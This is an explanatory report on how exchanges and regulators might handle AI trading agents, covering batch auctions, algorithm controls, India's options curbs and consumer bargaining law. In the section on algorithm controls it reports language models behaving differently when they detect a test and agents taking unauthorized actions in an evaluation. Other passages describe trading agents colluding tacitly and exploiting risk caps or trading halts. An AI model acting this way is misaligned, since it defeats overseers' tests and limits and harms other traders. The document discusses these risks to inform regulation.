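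Taiwan still uses batch auctions for odd lots, which are trades smaller than the standard unit of shares and are popular with private investors. In May 2026 the exchange was considering holding these auctions more often than every five seconds, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Taiwan News reports that a proposal to match these orders every second still needed regulators' approval.

### Why most exchanges still trade continuously

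Exchanges may have little financial reason to adopt batch auctions. Continuous trading increased volume in Taiwan, and exchanges earn fees on volume. They also sell faster connections and data, which traders would value less if speed stopped mattering. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes that major exchanges had not adopted frequent batch auctions, although some had tried related ideas. Turquoise, a platform of the London Stock Exchange, runs auctions at random times every few seconds.

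Many European auctions take their prices from continuous markets instead of setting their own. Aldridge describes a review in which the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, found that traders had tied 99.9% of orders in these auctions to prices from elsewhere. About 80% of trades took place at the midpoint between the continuous market's bid and ask. Such auctions may protect the people who use them, but they couldn't replace the continuous market because they depend on it for prices.

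Some traders would also lose from batching. In Aldridge's simulations, the total benefit to traders was 52% higher on a continuous public exchange than in batch auctions, partly because batching makes even the most urgent traders wait. But Aldridge also cites a 1992 model by Madhavan in which pooling orders can keep trading going when differences in information are severe enough to close a continuous market. Batching could therefore be most valuable when superior AI agents have made market makers unwilling to quote prices.

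A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to incoming messages. The US exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds. This mainly helps people whose orders follow the midpoint of prices on other exchanges. IEX reads those prices without the delay, so it can update such orders before a fast trader's order arrives. The delay doesn't help someone cancel an ordinary limit order, because the cancellation waits just as long as the fast trader's order.

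Delaying only the orders that accept posted prices would protect ordinary limit orders too. With a delay of 350 microseconds, a market maker who reacted 300 microseconds after its fastest rival would always cancel in time. Cboe proposed such a delay for one of its US exchanges in 2019, but the SEC rejected it in 2020 because Cboe hadn't shown that the delay wouldn't discriminate unfairly between traders.

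A speed bump on one exchange may also hurt people who trade on another. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* describes a model by Brolley and Cimon in which informed traders gather on the exchange without the delay. People who still trade there would then face wider spreads.

### Controls on trading algorithms

Many rules for trading algorithms aim to stop accidents. The EU's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, has applied since 2018. Its detailed rules require investment firms to test an algorithm before using it and to check each order automatically before it reaches the market. These checks block orders that are too large or priced too far from the market, and limit how many messages an algorithm sends. Firms must also monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem, and have a "kill functionality" that can cancel all their waiting orders at once.

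The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, applies to US brokers that connect customers to exchanges. These brokers must block orders that would exceed a preset financial limit or that look like mistakes. These checks therefore apply to orders from a private investor's AI agent even if the agent doesn't belong to a regulated trading firm.

The first case under the US rule shows that it mainly protects the firm placing the orders. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, and the SEC later fined it $12 million. Many of the traders on the other side profited from the mistake.

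The controls do little to protect people who trade against an algorithm that works well. A price check can stop an agent from paying $50 for a share that trades at $10, but not from buying at $10 because it has correctly worked out that the share is worth $11.

AI agents also make testing less reliable. Brunnermeier cites experiments in which language models behaved differently when they detected signs of a test. Passing a test before launch is weaker evidence of safety if the agent can tell the test from real trading. He also describes a UK AI Security Institute evaluation, run with some safeguards switched off, in which agents took 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs. Firms therefore have reason to enforce trading limits with separate software that the agent can't change.

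Even a secure limit can be based on the wrong measure. A firm may cap an agent's value at risk, an estimate of the loss the agent should exceed only on rare bad days. Brunnermeier notes that this estimate doesn't measure how large those rare losses could be. An agent that maximizes profit under the cap may find trades that steadily earn small amounts but occasionally lose a very large one.

Exchanges can also halt trading when prices move too far. Brunnermeier thinks these halts have helped contain sudden crashes by giving people time to work out what is happening. But he warns that AI traders could trigger a halt to shut out rivals, or take positions in advance to profit when trading resumes.

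### India's limits on options trading

India's securities regulator, SEBI, took a more direct approach by making risky contracts harder for small traders to buy. Its *Measures to Strengthen Equity Index Derivatives Framework for Increased Investor Protection* (2024) announced changes that took effect in stages from November 2024 to April 2025. Each exchange could offer weekly contracts on only one share index, down from several. The minimum contract size rose to 1.5–2 million rupees, and option buyers had to pay the full price upfront. Option sellers had to post more collateral on the day the contracts expired.

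These rules don't depend on knowing which traders use AI or how their systems work. Brunnermeier argues for simple rules like these when regulators understand less than the traders they supervise, because detailed rules give traders more ways to evade them. He acknowledges that blunt rules also discourage harmless trading. A larger minimum contract, for example, can stop a small investor from hedging as well as gambling.

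Patankar and Rath report that the number of individual traders fell 18%, from 10.6 million in the year to March 2025 to 8.75 million the next year. It was the first annual fall in a decade. About 4.6 million people who had traded in the first year didn't trade in the second, and the number of new traders fell by about 40%.

Turnover fell at first and then more than recovered. The table shows average daily spending on index options.

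| Period | Billion rupees a day |
|---|---|
| April–November 2024 | 659 |
| December 2024–March 2025 | 548 |
| April–September 2025 | 592 |
| October 2025–March 2026 | 817 |

By March 2026 it had reached 1,185 billion rupees a day, about twice the level of April 2024. Weekly contracts' share of turnover in index options fell from 98% to about 82% after the change, then returned to 97% as trading moved to the weekly contracts that remained. However, the share of turnover on a contract's last day fell from 70% to 59%, so some trading shifted away from the shortest bets.

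Patankar and Rath caution against concluding from the figures that SEBI's measures caused the fall in participation. The number of traders had started falling before November 2024, and the government had raised the tax on these trades that October. In their data, the number of people trading index options fell by 26.8% between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, while the number trading options on individual companies fell by 9.4%. The tax applied to both, but the limit on weekly contracts applied only to index options. This difference suggests that the measures contributed to the fall, although something else could have affected index options at the same time.

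IANS's *SEBI curbs retail F&O losses by 18 pc in FY26* (2026) reports that the Indian government told Parliament SEBI's measures had helped reduce small traders' total losses by 18%. In the sample behind that figure, the number of traders fell by 20% and the average loss rose by about 2%, so the whole reduction came from having fewer traders.

Among the firms on the other side, foreign investors' profits before costs fell by 55%, while those of proprietary trading firms fell by only 3%. The measures evidently didn't remove whatever advantage the proprietary firms had. But the measures may still have helped many people by persuading them to stop a losing activity.

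In September 2026 SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said that losses were still high and that the regulator had to balance protecting investors with developing the market. According to The New Indian Express' *Options trading dominating market, retail losses still high* (2026), he also said that about 90% of traders who kept trading after two straight years of losses lost money again the next year. Moneycontrol's *F&O Trading Rules* (2026) describes a further SEBI rule change, a new way of settling contracts from December 7, 2026, meant to reduce the effect of unusual share price movements near the market's close.

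### Brunnermeier's proposals for AI traders

Brunnermeier suggests requiring a person to approve an AI agent's trades above a certain size. He sees a problem with any threshold, because one set too high lets the agent act alone when mistakes matter most, and one set too low gives people so many trades to approve that they stop checking them. A person who can't understand why the agent proposed a trade has to approve it blindly, so the rule makes them legally responsible without giving them real control.

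A rule that requires human approval only for trades above a certain size would be easy to avoid. An agent that traded gradually, like the informed trader in Kyle's model, might never need approval. A limit on the agent's total position would prevent this. It would also let the human judge whether the firm could afford to lose that much, without having to follow the agent's reasoning. But approval mainly protects the agent's owner, since the person who approves a profitable trade has no reason to reject it because someone else will lose.

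He suggests holding firms liable for collusive results and making them prove their innocence. US and EU laws against price-fixing generally require evidence that firms agreed or coordinated. The two trading agents in Dou and colleagues' simulations never communicated, so there would be no agreement to find.

A regulator would find it hard to judge results fairly, however. Those two agents made about 10% more than they would have by competing. In Kyle's model, the competitive profit is proportional to the amount of uninformed trading. A regulator that overestimated this amount by 10% would think the two agents were competing, and one that underestimated it might punish agents that really were competing. Liability would be more practical in markets with many agents, where a successful cartel would make several times the competitive profit.

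Brunnermeier also proposes making collusion harder through batch auctions, random auction times and less detailed public data. These measures could work against agents that watch prices and punish rivals for trading too much. They wouldn't help where agents avoid competition only because they drew the wrong lesson from unlucky trades. Less detailed data would also leave other investors with less information.

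Requiring firms to use different kinds of AI could make coordination harder. Brunnermeier cites research by Anand and colleagues in which Q-learning programs coordinated more than language models did. But different systems may also make different forecasts, so diversity could increase people's losses even if it prevents collusion. In the earlier example based on Kyle's model, two competing agents with separate forecasts cost uninformed traders $4,000. Two agents that shared one forecast and colluded perfectly would act as a single trader and cost them $3,536. Diversity would still make prices more accurate and reduce the risk that one flaw affects every firm.

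His most ambitious proposal would bar the public release of any AI model or AI-based financial product until the financial supervisor has a more capable model. A better model could help the supervisor detect strategies that its staff would miss. But the rule would cover only public releases, so a trading firm could keep a stronger model for its own use. The supervisor might also have to get its model from a company whose products it was judging.

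Staff would then have the same difficulty understanding their own model. Brunnermeier expects that AI-equipped traders could keep an advantage over a central bank even if the bank used AI too. Rules written by AI might also be too complicated for the public to understand. A supervisor's model would probably be most useful for finding suspicious trades whose effects people could then check from the records.

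### Consumer deals and private bargaining

No exchange sets the rules when someone haggles with a shop's AI agent. The EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. The law set August 2, 2026, as the start date for this duty. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to sell something online by misleading people into thinking it is human.

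Disclosing that a negotiator is an AI agent might help people bargain a little harder. In Godazgar and colleagues' experiment, players offered less to opponents they believed were AI. But this disclosure doesn't tell buyers what an AI seller knows about them or the goods.

Other laws require sellers to disclose that a price is personalized. Since May 2022, EU law has required businesses to tell online customers when an automated system has personalized a price for them. A New York law from 2025 requires many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has set a price using their personal data. A customer who sees such a notice has a reason to look for another quote, but the notice won't help much if no other seller has the product.

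Banning the use of personal data to set prices would help some buyers but prevent some deals. In the earlier example, where a car owner's AI agent knew exactly what each buyer would pay, a ban would raise buyers' average gain from zero to $500 but cause half the deals to fail. Forced disclosure had a similar trade-off in the insurance model.

A human agent, such as a real estate agent, generally owes clients a duty of loyalty, which means putting their interests first. An AI agent may not owe this duty itself, because the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as tools and not as legal agents. Any duty therefore falls on the company that provides the program. US brokers must act in private investors' best interest when they recommend trades, but a company that supplies a shopping agent has no comparable general duty. Secretly steering customers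 toward worse deals could still break laws against deceptive practices.

Companies can be responsible for what their AI agents tell customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. Rulings like this give companies a reason to stop their agents from making false claims, but an agent can exploit a customer without saying anything false.

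Deals between agents can also be binding even if no person has reviewed them, under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted. The act lets a person cancel after making a mistake with another party's program, if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct the mistake and they act promptly. That could help someone who typed 100 instead of 10, but it would be less useful to the person in Anthropic's market whose own agent bought a snowboard they already had.

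Pre-trade limits are the easiest trading rule to use in private deals, because an owner can set one without the other side's help. As on an exchange, they prevent disastrous deals but not mediocre ones.

A batch auction needs someone to collect the offers, and a buyer's agent can do something similar by asking several shops for their final price by the same deadline. The shops would then gain nothing by replying first and would have to compete on price. This works well for a refrigerator that many shops sell, but does little for a house or a used car, because the offers are for different things and each seller may know about different faults.

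The right to cancel can be more useful than a rule about the price when goods have hidden faults. EU consumers who buy online from a business can generally return goods within 14 days without giving a reason. A buyer who pays $6,500 for a car worth $4,000 can get the money back if the fault appears within that period. The right doesn't cover purchases from private sellers. Many US states require home sellers to disclose faults they know about, which reduces the advantage of a seller who has lived in the house.

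The law has long been less protective when the advantage comes from public news. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), a New Orleans merchant bought tobacco after learning that the War of 1812 had ended but before the seller knew, and peace soon raised the price. The US Supreme Court said the merchant had no duty to share news that was equally available to both sides. An AI agent that reads the news first and calls a private seller benefits from the same principle, and no exchange can pause the deal until the seller learns the news.

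Rules are also harder to enforce in private bargaining. Exchanges keep records of every order, so investigators can compare what different traders paid at the same moment. Haggling leaves separate records with each company, and a customer sees only one of them. Regulators could send test buyers with different profiles to negotiate for the same product. If the seller's agent consistently charged more to buyers who seemed rushed or poorly informed, regulators would have evidence of the practice without having to understand how the agent made its decisions.
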